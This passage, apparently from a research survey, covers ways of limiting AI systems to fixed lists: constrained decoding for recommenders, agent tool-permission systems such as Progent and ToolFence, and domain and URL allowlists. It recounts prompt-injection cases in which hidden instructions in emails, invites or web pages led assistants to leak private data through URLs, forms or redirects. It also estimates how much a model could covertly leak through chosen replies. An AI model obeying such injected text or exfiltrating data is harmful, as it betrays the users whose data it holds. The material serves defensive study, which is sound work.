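YouTube's engineers wanted one model to serve several products, each with its own list of permitted items, such as videos from the past week, items for a particular region, or goods in stock. This rule was simpler to enforce because each list stays fixed while the model writes, but they had less time to enforce it, with a target of ten milliseconds or less per code. In early tests, an ordinary trie on the main processor doubled the time the model took.

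The STATIC method turns the trie into a table. Each numbered position in the trie has a row that lists the permitted next codes and the position each one leads to. Specialised AI chips work best when every step reads the same amount of data, so at each level of the trie, STATIC reads as many entries as the largest row needs and ignores the surplus. For the first two codes, where there are many branches, it uses a complete lookup table.

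Su and colleagues tested STATIC on a list of about 20 million videos uploaded in the previous seven days, out of a total of 100 million to a billion. STATIC added 0.033 milliseconds per code, or 0.25% of the model's running time, compared with 31.3 milliseconds for a trie on the main processor. Some quicker approximations did not guarantee that every output was on the list. One, based on hashing, wrongly accepted 2.1% of invalid continuations and was still far slower than STATIC.

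They then used the constrained model as an extra source of suggestions for a feed of short videos. Every suggestion from the model met the seven-day rule. Views of videos from the past week rose by 5.1%, and the share of suggestions that users clicked rose by 0.15%. The experiment added a new source and a new rule together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rule.

STATIC can also make a model recommend items absent from its training data. On three sets of Amazon reviews, Su and colleagues held back the newest 2% of items during training, then tested the model on users whose next item was one of them. The table shows how often the first recommendation was correct.

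| | Beauty | Sports | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Random choice from the new items | 0.42% | 0.27% | 0.42% |
| Separately trained matching model | 0.88% | 0.85% | 0.49% |
| Constrained to the new items | 4.29% | 1.24% | 4.39% |

The constrained model did about ten times as well as chance on beauty products and toys, presumably because new items share codes with familiar ones. But the test was much easier because the list contained only new items and always included the answer. A shop doesn't know in advance that a customer's next purchase will be something new, so the result is more relevant to recommending new arrivals than to general recommendations.

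Su and colleagues build the table offline and leave handling real-time stock changes to future work. An item that sells out stays on the list until the next rebuild.

### Catalogue items inside open text

A shopping assistant has to converse as well as name items, so Liao and colleagues trained their model to write special markers before and after each item. The decoder allows only catalogue items between the markers and any text elsewhere. Spotify's system does the same with Semantic IDs. Its trained model wrote valid IDs 98% of the time even without the trie that restricts decoding to valid IDs, and the trie prevents the remaining errors.

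The guarantee applies only inside these spans, and the model itself has to open them. When Liao and colleagues only described the markers in a prompt, between 2.6% and 11.9% of recommendations were still outside the catalogue. In a conversation that mixed maths problems with a request for ten items, the prompted model opened exactly ten spans in 40% to 72% of its replies to the request. Trained models did so at least 99.8% of the time. Even a trained model can still mention an unlisted product outside the spans.

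A recommended item can be in the catalogue and still be wrong for the user. In the best result Liao and colleagues report, the ten recommendations included the item the user chose next 17% of the time. Users might have liked some of the other recommendations, but an item's presence in the catalogue isn't evidence that they would.

A recommender limited to valid items can still repeat them. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*, Goksu, Yilmaz and Oguducu (2026) added a trie to a film recommender without retraining it. Films from outside the catalogue fell from 2.08% of recommendations to none, while repeats within a list rose from 3.12% to 4.86%. Unlike Uber's system, theirs did not block items it had already listed.

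The wording of the entries also affected variety. Goksu and colleagues compared titles written like "The Matrix" with the catalogue's form, "Matrix, The". Moving the article to the front made 18.4% of all titles start with the same token. With the catalogue's form, recommendations covered 47.9% of the catalogue instead of 41.4%, and the model found the user's next film more often. The shape of the trie may not be the only cause, because changing the titles also changed the training text.

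Training can narrow a recommender's choices further. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), every output is a catalogue item, but a model rewarded based on other users' behaviour tended to rank the same items first for everyone. In one setting, it ranked only 133 different items first, compared with 356 for a model trained on random rewards.

A trie also does not make recommendations equally good for different groups. Goksu and colleagues tried to improve fairness by training on equal numbers of examples from men and women, but the gap between the two groups in how often the model found the next film grew from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. A similar adjustment for age reduced some differences. All of these models used the same catalogue constraint.

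The text that accompanies a real item can still be false. De Nadai and colleagues had another language model rate Spotify's explanations from 0 to 5. For podcast episodes, the explanations scored 3.28 for faithfulness to the episode and 2.79 for faithfulness to what the user had listened to. Scores for artists were above 4. The training method may partly explain the unfaithful text. To create training examples, the researchers showed a larger model what each user had played next and asked it to explain why that choice suited the user. The recommender therefore learned to justify a choice, whether or not it gave the real reason.

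Wrongly describing a real product can do more harm than inventing one. A customer can't order an invented pizza, but someone with a nut allergy might order a real one that the assistant has wrongly described as nut-free. Uber's results page avoids this risk because the model writes only identifiers and layout tags, so the app can take each description from the catalogue.

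## How do tool permissions limit what an agent can do?

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to check that a change hasn't broken anything, and the model requests its command-line tool, `Bash`, with the command `npm test`. Nothing has run yet. Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on Claude Code sets out the checks that follow:

1. Hooks, which are scripts the developer supplies, can refuse the call.
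2. A matching deny rule refuses it.
3. A matching ask rule sends it to the developer's application for confirmation.
4. The permission mode may approve it outright or pass it on.
5. A matching allow rule approves it.
6. If no earlier step has settled the matter, the developer's application decides. In `dontAsk` mode, the program refuses the call instead.

If an allow rule covers `npm test`, the call passes at step five, and the program runs the tests and returns the output to the model. After a refusal, the model typically receives an error message and can try another way to finish the task.

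The `allowed_tools` setting, which holds the allow rules, works as an allowlist only in `dontAsk` mode. Even then, some calls run without being listed, including file reads inside the working folder and shell commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only.

### Hiding tools and checking calls

Like a tool gateway, Claude Code can hide tools from the model and check each call. According to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool, such as `Bash`, removes the tool from the model's context. A narrower rule, such as `Bash(rm *)`, leaves the tool visible and blocks only matching deletion commands.

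Developers can hide only whole tools from a model. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how to authorize agents' actions, point out that showing the model fewer tools doesn't limit what each remaining tool can do.

Li and colleagues tested a defence called Tool Filter, in which a model picks the tools a task needs and the system removes the rest. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data. Tool Filter cut the rate of successful attacks from 21.2% to 1.5%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 66.3% to 48.3%, presumably because the filter sometimes removed a tool the agent needed. Tool Filter was also weaker against attacks that kept a permitted tool but changed its arguments.

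A check on each tool call can examine its arguments, but these may not show whether the call should be allowed. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address, and the model proposes sending them. The email service receives a valid credential and an outside recipient, so a check there has to allow this message or refuse all outside mail. A check around the email tool can restrict recipients, but it can't distinguish this message from one the user asked for.

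Only a check inside the program that runs the agent can trace the request back to the invitation, but another agent might call the email tool without going through that program. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks at several layers. Their system could block the request without recognising the invitation as malicious, because the user asked for a summary, which requires neither salary records nor outgoing mail.

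### Allow, ask and deny rules

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. It applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a deny rule blocks `aws *`, which covers every command for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect.

Other programs check rules in a different order. Docker's program for running agents checks allow rules before ask rules, according to its *Permissions* documentation. Suppose a team allows all `git` commands but adds an ask rule for `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server. Claude Code would ask before uploading, but Docker's program would upload without asking because the allow rule matches first. A team that moved these rules from Claude Code to Docker's program would lose the confirmation step.

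Rules for shell commands are hard to write well because they compare text. Claude Code splits a combined command into its parts and requires permission for each, so a rule that allows the first part doesn't also allow the second. But the same request can be written in many ways. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses, which no longer matches if the address starts with `https` instead of `http`, or if an option comes before the address. Such a mismatch would hold up legitimate downloads if the rule allows commands, or miss commands it should have blocked if the rule denies them. Anthropic calls such patterns fragile and recommends a separate web tool with a list of domains, backed by a sandbox that limits network access.

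### From tools to tasks and steps

The table extends Li and colleagues' payment example, with a tool named `send_money`, to four levels of detail.

| Level | What the list permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calling `send_money` | Any recipient, any amount |
| Argument | Sending up to $500 to approved payees | Paying the wrong approved payee |
| Task | Sending $100 to the payee in the bill the user named | Paying the same bill twice |
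| Step | Sending it once, after the agent has read the bill | Paying a forged bill |

Surapani and colleagues also limit how much of a tool's output the model can see and how much authority an agent can pass to another agent working for it.

If a developer writes the rules for tools and arguments only once, the same rules have to serve every task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses email to show why this is a problem. An agent needs to send an email if the user asks it to update Alice. If the user asks only for a summary of unread messages, the same tool gives an attacker a way to extract data. A list broad enough for both tasks can't prevent the leak, so the Progent system writes a list for each task and changes it as the agent works.

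### Progent

In Progent, a language model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes rules about tool names and arguments. Ordinary software checks every tool call against these rules, applying prohibitions first and blocking any call that no rule covers.

Shi and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes also permitting tools that read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

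The model now reads outside content when it updates the rules, so an attacker could try to persuade it to add a harmful permission. Progent guards against this by comparing the old and new rules with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that the rules $P$ permit. The new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P) ,$$

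which means that they permit nothing the old rules did not. Limiting the Slack recipient meets this condition. Adding the Slack tools does not, and nor would adding a tool that forwards the inbox to a stranger. Both changes need approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent still completed about as many tasks. But in these tests Progent automatically approved every proposed expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the safeguard against unapproved expansion contributed nothing to the results. The results mainly show that a model, here GPT-4o, can write good rules. The first set of rules, without later updates, reduced the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%.

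On AgentDojo, successful attacks fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them. Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never permit payments to unrestricted recipients. Only 6% of rule updates were expansions that needed review.

Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that gets an AI travel agent to book a different hotel. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests.

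### ToolFence

Li and colleagues' system, ToolFence, also derives its limits from the user's request, but it can specify where each value must come from, and when and how many times the agent may make a call. Before the agent reads any emails, web pages or other untrusted content, a separate model receives the request and a reviewed copy of the tool descriptions. It doesn't receive third-party descriptions, so a malicious description can't create a permission.

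The model writes a permission for each action the task seems to need. To pay the $100 bill, it permits one use of `send_money`. The amount must match the request, and the recipient must appear in what the agent read from that bill during this session. The permission can leave less sensitive arguments to the agent.

Ordinary software then decides whether a proposed call $c$ fits a permission $\gamma$. Leaving out the symbols for the current state, the rule is

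$$g(c, \gamma) = \text{StageOK} \wedge \text{ToolEffectOK} \wedge \text{BindOK} \wedge (\kappa_\gamma > 0) ,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". The task must have reached the right stage, the tool and its effect must match, every sensitive value must come from the specified source, and at least one permitted use, counted by $\kappa_\gamma$, must remain. The software reserves a use before it runs the call, so two simultaneous calls can't both spend the same permission.

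If the agent needs a permission that the first model left out, another model reviews the request separately from the agent. If that model approves, ToolFence adds a permission for the exact values in the request, and the agent has to propose the call again and pass the same check.

The table gives results for agents running on Qwen3-max, a model from Alibaba. Tasks completed are those without an attack.

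| Test | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, ToolFence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB, including planted memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox, malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB, attacks over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

ToolFence only slightly reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, but on AgentLAB it still let through more than a quarter of the attacks. These attacks spread their instructions across several records, so a harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task and the reviewing model may approve it. On a sample of 200 AgentDojo cases, an agent with ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as one without a defence. ToolFence's AgentDojo results aren't directly comparable with Progent's, because the agents ran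 on different models and faced different sets of attacks.

Li and colleagues also tested ToolFence with parts removed, using Llama 3.3 on ASB. Without the checks on arguments, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. When permissions were fixed at the start of a task, the attack success rate hardly changed, but the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence at all.

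Another test measured how many unauthorised calls got through as permissions became more specific.

| What the permission specifies | AgentDojo banking | ASB |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 89% | 89% |
| Tool and source of values | 85% | 80% |
| The same, plus the step | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus the number of uses | 6% | 0% |

The researchers added the wrong-step and repeated calls themselves, so the size of each drop depends on their mix of cases, not on how often real attackers use each method. The five calls that still got through all came from one banking task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence allowed these calls because the account came from the user.

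### Choosing from prewritten actions

The strictest design lets the model read only the user's request. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) call it the action-selector pattern in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Developers write a fixed set of actions, the model picks one or more that suit the request, and the results never return to the model. A customer-service agent, for example, might be able to retrieve a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the password-change page or the payment-details page.

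An attacker can't redirect this agent by hiding instructions in an order record or a web page, because the model never reads them. The user's message could still contain an attack, but it can lead only to an action on the list. A looser version lets the model fill in blanks in the listed actions, such as the values in a prewritten database query, which brings back the risk of a wrong or malicious value.

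Limiting an agent to prewritten commands requires developers to anticipate what people will ask for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and organises files. With prewritten commands, most of the work moves into designing those commands, and the assistant loses most of its ability to search by meaning. For a furniture shop's chatbot, they propose a list of expected requests and a program that accepts any message similar enough to one of them. This program would wrongly block a reasonable question that nobody had foreseen. The model also can't act on what it finds, so a customer who wants to cancel an order only if it hasn't shipped needs a single prewritten action that both checks and cancels.

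Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a compromise called plan-then-execute, in which the model commits to a sequence of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. For example, if the user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the model plans to read the calendar and then write to the boss's address. Malicious text in the calendar can't add a third call or change that address, but it can alter the body of the email. The model also can't adapt the plan if the right second step depends on the result of the first.

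In a related design, the model writes its plan as a program. Li and colleagues tested one such system, CaMeL, with Qwen3-max on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% without a defence, and took about 13 times as long.

### Who writes the list

An agent's developer knows what its tools do but can't foresee every task. Users also have to trust the developer's choices. Docker warns that a downloaded agent's developer can set a default mode in which every tool call runs without a prompt, although a user's own setting takes precedence. Software projects can also include permission rules. Claude Code applies a shared project's deny and ask rules immediately, but applies its allow rules only after the user has seen them and accepted the project as trusted.

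Administrators can set rules for a whole organisation. In Claude Code, lower-level settings can't override these rules, and a prohibition at any level overrides a permission at any other. This suits a rule against exporting customer data, but if an administrator forbids all `aws` commands, an engineer whose job is to inspect the company's cloud account can't add an exception.

Users know what they want done, but few will write a precise rule for each request. Claude Code can write one when a user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again. Approving `npm test` this way saves the rule `npm test *` for all future sessions in that project. Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent approval requests tire users and lead them to grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions.

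A model can write a new list of allowed tools for every task in seconds, but it can leave out a necessary tool or include a harmful one. Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

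Several of these people may contribute rules to the same agent, so the system also needs to rank their rules. Progent checks the highest-ranking rules first and moves to lower-ranking ones only for calls that the higher ones don't mention. If the organisation permits a call that the user has forbidden, Progent therefore allows it, whereas Claude Code would refuse it.

### Measures the field lacks

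Surapani and colleagues conclude that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these limits. They want researchers to report the share of attacks prevented, false denials, delay, the burden on users, the effort of writing the rules, how well the controls work with an organisation's existing identity systems, and whether the controls preserve the records needed for an audit.

Task completion rates don't reliably show how often permissions block legitimate calls, because an agent can fail for unrelated reasons or work around an unnecessary refusal after wasting several steps. Li and colleagues counted these false denials in their test of increasingly specific permissions, and ToolFence refused none of 227 legitimate calls. Those calls came from a small set of banking tasks and memory attacks, so the result may not hold for a busy office assistant.

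Progent's 6% is useful evidence about user burden, but because it is a share of updates, it doesn't show how many approval requests a person would face in a working day or how carefully they would read the later ones. Surapani and colleagues suggest that each request should show the action, its arguments and the content that prompted it, and let the user approve the action once, narrow it or refuse it.

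Attack rates also count a leaked calendar entry the same as an irreversible payment. Surapani and colleagues would prefer to score a defence by the most serious action an attacker could still cause. This score would also need to cover permitted calls that do harm only in combination, which checks on individual calls can miss.

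## How does limiting an agent to approved websites work?

When an agent browses the web, a page can contain hidden instructions that redirect it, and the agent can send private data to someone who shouldn't have it. Limiting the agent to a list of approved sites makes both harder for an attacker to achieve. The attacker has to get the instructions onto a listed site and needs a place on a listed site to receive the data.

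A defence can make it harder to steal data without blocking malicious instructions. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a Lockdown Mode that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. The software developer Simon Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, quotes OpenAI's warning that the mode doesn't keep malicious instructions out of what ChatGPT reads. Instructions in a stored copy of a web page or an uploaded file could still make an answer wrong, but there would be far fewer ways for them to send the user's data anywhere.

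### How a web address carries data

In the address `shop.example/search?q=red+shoes`, the domain is `shop.example`, and the rest specifies a page and shows the shop what the customer wants. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. Opening an address can therefore send information to the site's owner. If hidden instructions cause a model to open an address on an attacker's site with the user's private details added to the end, the attacker can read those details in the log. The user may not notice, because apps often request addresses in the background to load images or preview links.

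*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this worked against an agent running on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The user asked the agent to summarize a web page that contained instructions to send out a secret the agent could see. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 88% of 480 runs, and in 95% of the successful attacks its reply to the user looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, it never contacted that server.

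The researchers then compared defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Labels marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and labels | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |

The allowlist blocked every request because the attacker's domain was clearly not one of the four approved domains, but the agent was no less likely to follow the instructions. The high rates in the other rows come from a small model with the secret placed directly in its context, so they are weak evidence of how often a current commercial agent would obey.

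A domain list also doesn't have to detect private data, because it checks only where a request is going. Lan and colleagues found that an attacker could split a secret across several requests so that a filter searching for passwords or keys would not flag any of them, but splitting the secret doesn't affect a check on the destination.

### Tools, networks and browsers

Anthropic's *Web search tool* has an optional domain list that determines which sites can appear in the results. A separate tool, which fetches whole pages, handles entries with paths differently, according to Anthropic. The entry `example.com/blog` limits a search to the blog, but the fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. That entry would permit no fetches on an allowlist and block none on a denylist.

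Products also handle subdomains differently. Anthropic's web tools include them automatically, but in Docker's program an entry for `example.com` covers only that domain, according to Docker's *Policies*. Copying a list from one product to the other would therefore change what an agent could reach.

Coding agents also run shell commands, so they need a filter on the network itself. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Code*, Claude Code's sandbox sends all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each domain. Anthropic says that if a command tries to reach an unlisted domain, the user can refuse, allow it once or add the domain to the list permanently.

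The defaults for coding agents are fairly strict.

| Agent | Internet access by default |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, in the cloud | None while the agent works |
| OpenAI's Codex, on the user's computer | None |
| Claude Code, in the cloud | Package registries and other domains on Anthropic's list |
| GitHub's Copilot agent, in the cloud | Certain GitHub hosts and a recommended list for downloading software |

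Codex in the cloud can still install the software it needs, because a setup stage with full internet access runs first. The system removes any stored secrets before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Users who want the agent itself to go online can start from an empty list, allow everything, or choose a preset called "Common dependencies". The preset has 71 domains, all listed in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*. Most distribute programming languages, packages or operating systems, but the list also includes `github.com` and `google.com`.

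An allowlist will sometimes block a download the agent needs. According to GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall*, when the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the code change it submits for review, so reviewers can spot these mistakes.

OpenAI (2026) uses both an allowlist and a denylist when its own staff run Codex. The agent can reach expected domains, can't reach forbidden ones, and needs a person's approval for unfamiliar ones. Its web searches use only OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so a site's owner never receives the agent's request. A stored page can still contain malicious instructions.

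Codex users can also limit requests to methods such as GET, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. This blocks ordinary uploads, but an agent can still send data out by putting it in the web address of a GET request.

Tool and network filters around the agent can miss requests made by the user's browser. Many assistants display their replies as web pages. If a reply contains an image, the browser fetches it immediately, with no tool call for a gateway to check. A web app can restrict this with a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the page may load images and other material. Several well-known leaks have gone through domains that these policies allowed.

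### Why approving a domain is coarse

A domain on an allowlist is a parameterised entry, meaning the model can fill in the rest of the address. Approving the domain also allows whatever the site does in response to that address.

An approved site may redirect an agent, or forward it to another address. Companies use redirects for logins and for counting clicks. If a filter checks only the first domain, a redirect can take the agent to a site that isn't on the list. Checking every new connection stops ordinary redirects to unlisted sites, but it doesn't stop an approved site from passing on the agent's data from its own servers.

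Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, had this weakness in 2025. Willison recounts in *12 posts tagged “content-security-policy”* that its policy permitted images from any subdomain of Microsoft Teams, and one of those subdomains forwarded requests to outside addresses. The security group Aim Labs showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot leak private data through that subdomain. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

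A domain may also host material from many people. The email app Superhuman permitted images from `docs.google.com`, which hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and collect the answers. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, showed how an attacker could exploit this. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden instructions in one message led the assistant to submit the contents of other emails to a form that the researchers controlled. Some of those emails contained financial, legal or medical information. The user didn't have to open the malicious message or click on anything.

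PromptArmor reported the problem on the evening of Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday and deployed a first fix on Tuesday. More fixes followed, the last of them on 11 January 2026, and PromptArmor published its account the next day.

The browser enforced the policy as written, and nobody had broken into Google. Willison (2026), in *12th January 2026*, traced the leak to the one rule allowing images from a Google domain, since a form on that domain can store data sent in a GET request. In April 2026, PromptArmor reported in *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* that OpenAI's Codex had a similar leak through Google Forms, and that OpenAI had also fixed it.

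Shared hosts also weaken the protection against incoming instructions. Docker warns that allowing `github.com` permits any content on it, including content from other users. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a problem described on GitHub, where the description contains a command that sends details of the user's latest code change to an outside server. With the "Common dependencies" list, the agent could read the malicious description but couldn't reach that server, because its domain isn't among the 71 on the list. The list wouldn't stop an attacker who could collect the data on GitHub itself. Many programming tasks need GitHub, so developers can't simply leave it off.

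Even a domain with a single owner can change owners. A domain on Salesforce's allowlist expired, and researchers registered it.

### When a short list is enough

A strict site list works best for an agent with a narrow job. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce and needs access to only two domains. The records might still contain text written by outsiders, such as an enquiry from a web form, so the list doesn't remove the danger of outsiders' instructions reaching the agent.

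The user's request can also supply the allowlist. If the user names a recipient or a site, *Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on controlling where agents send data, proposes allowing only that destination. This rule works regardless of what the message contains, so there is no need to search the text for secrets, which can block legitimate messages. But if the user asks the agent to find something on the web without naming a site, the method sets no domain rule for page visits, because the task normally involves following links and would fail if they were all blocked. Other checks are left to handle suspicious addresses.

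OpenAI argues that a list of well-known sites works poorly for general browsing. One reason is redirects, and the other is that people visit far more than a handful of popular sites, so a rigid list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages. Users would get used to clicking through them and might do the same when a warning mattered. OpenAI gives no figures for this, but the argument is consistent with the concern that frequent approval requests lead users to grant broad permissions.

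### OpenAI's public-address rule

In January 2026, OpenAI described an alternative that approves exact addresses instead of domains. A crawler, a program that explores the web by following links as search engines do, records the public addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT automatically opens a page or loads an image, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If it has, ChatGPT can proceed without asking the user.

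An address that is already on the public web, independently of the user's conversation, is much less likely to contain that user's secrets. Suppose an attacker wants ChatGPT to request an address ending in the subject line of a private email. The attacker can publish any number of addresses for the crawler to find, but can't publish that one without knowing or guessing the subject line. The same reasoning applies to the abuse of redirects and Google Forms, because the address containing the stolen data would be new even if the domain were trustworthy.

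The crawler's record is an allowlist built by a rule that automatically adds every address the crawler encounters, so it can grow far longer than a list a security team could write by hand. Each address is fixed, so the model cannot insert private data into it. The list therefore restricts what the agent can send more than a typical list of domains does, even though it is much longer.

When an address doesn't match, the system treats it as unverified. It either prompts the agent to try a different website or, before opening the link, shows the user the address and a warning that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation. Harmless addresses could fail the check too, such as the address of a page published a minute ago or a private link to a shared document, so this rule also produces false denials. Whether users see fewer warnings than with a list of popular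 sites depends on how much of the web the crawler has covered.

OpenAI limits its guarantee to preventing the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. It does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site won't contain harmful instructions or try to manipulate the user, or that browsing is safe in general. The crawler's record can include an attacker's page. The rule covers outgoing data, while other defences, such as training the model to resist injected instructions and monitoring for attacks, deal with incoming content.

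OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the protection Safe Url. It says most attempts to make ChatGPT leak data fail because the model refuses. In the remaining cases, Safe Url either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. It also covers page visits in OpenAI's Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports.

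*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the approach a significant improvement. The blog's author, who first reported the problem to OpenAI in 2023, notes that an agent can still leak small amounts of information through which public addresses it visits. The protection also works only where developers remember to apply it, and an earlier version was missing from ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps.

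Anthropic instead lets Claude fetch only exact addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results, according to its *Web fetch tool* documentation. Claude therefore can't make up an address and fetch it. The table compares how the three rules treat two requests.

| Rule | An old public article on a little-known site | A new address on a well-known site, with private data added by the model |
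|---|---|---|
| List of well-known domains | Blocked | Opened |
| OpenAI's public addresses | Opened, if the crawler has seen it | Blocked, or opened only if the user agrees |
| Anthropic's addresses from the conversation | Opened, if the user or a search supplied it | Blocked |

The third rule depends on what counts as part of the conversation. Claude's fetch tool originally accepted links from pages it had already fetched, so an attacker's page could add permitted addresses. Willison (2026), in *15th July 2026*, reports that the researcher Ayush Paul used this gap to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and that Anthropic closed it by stopping the tool from following links it finds in fetched pages. The fix also blocks harmless links in those pages unless the user or a search supplies the address.

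## What does a closed output space guarantee?

If a program checks every output against a fixed list and stops anything that isn't on it, only listed outputs get through. With $M$ for the model, $x$ for everything the model has read and $L$ for the list, the guarantee is

$$\text{for every } M \text{ and every } x: \quad \text{output}(M, x) \in L \cup \{\text{no output}\} .$$

An agent's output is the action the system carries out. The guarantee holds for any model, even one with aims its operator wouldn't like or one following an attacker's instructions, because the check doesn't depend on why the model chose an action.

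The guarantee depends on the system around the model. Every route from the model to the outside world has to go through the check. A limit on a payment tool achieves little if the agent can also open the bank's website in a browser. The model must not be able to change the list or the program that applies it, so an agent shouldn't have write access to the file that holds its permissions. The operator also has to know what each entry does. Otherwise the agent may keep to the list and still do something the operator never intended.

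For a general-purpose entry, nobody can fully meet that last condition. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent and input, whether the agent will run a dangerous program. The paper counts a program as dangerous if it behaves exactly like some given dangerous program, even if its code is different. The proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program, waits for it to finish and then runs a dangerous one. To predict whether this agent will run the dangerous program, an algorithm would have to predict whether the harmless one ever finishes, which no algorithm can do for all programs. With limits on memory and running time, the problem is solvable in principle but still intractable in general. These are worst-case results, so a checker can still recognise many dangerous programs. They don't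 affect a list of a thousand prewritten replies, because a person can read every reply.

Training a model to refuse gives weaker protection than a closed output space, because it makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note that defences based on learned behaviour generally provide no hard guarantee. In their tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no added defence. Their 95% confidence interval still allows a true success rate of up to 0.4% for attacks of the same kind, and they warn that attackers who adapt to the model might do better.

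Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This is why Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. If an allowlist check works, every attempt to produce an output that isn't on the list has zero chance of success. However, a trained refusal can apply to free text, for which nobody could write a complete list.

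### How much information a choice can carry

A closed list also limits how much a model can communicate. Someone who sees which of $N$ fixed entries the model chose learns at most $\log_2 N$ bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Over $k$ choices the model can produce $N^k$ different sequences, so the total is at most

$$\log_2 N^k = k \log_2 N .$$

A customer-service model that picks from 1,024 prewritten replies can convey at most 10 bits per reply, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and at most 500 bits in 50 replies. If the model could write freely, a single reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 could convey up to $100 \times \log_2 100{,}000$, or about 1,660 bits, more than three times the maximum for all 50 prewritten replies.

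Both figures are upper limits. A model that always sends the same greeting conveys no information, and ordinary English is too predictable to carry close to 1,660 bits, though a model leaking data needn't write ordinary English. The limit for listed replies counts only the information conveyed by the choice of entry. An observer may learn more from how long the model takes to reply or whether it replies at all, and if a listed reply has a blank to fill in, the model can convey more through what it writes there.

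The limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. At 10 bits per reply, leaking a one-megabyte customer file would take 800,000 replies. A ten-digit account number (33 bits) would take four replies, and a 256-bit encryption key would take 26, if the recipient knew how the replies encoded the data.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

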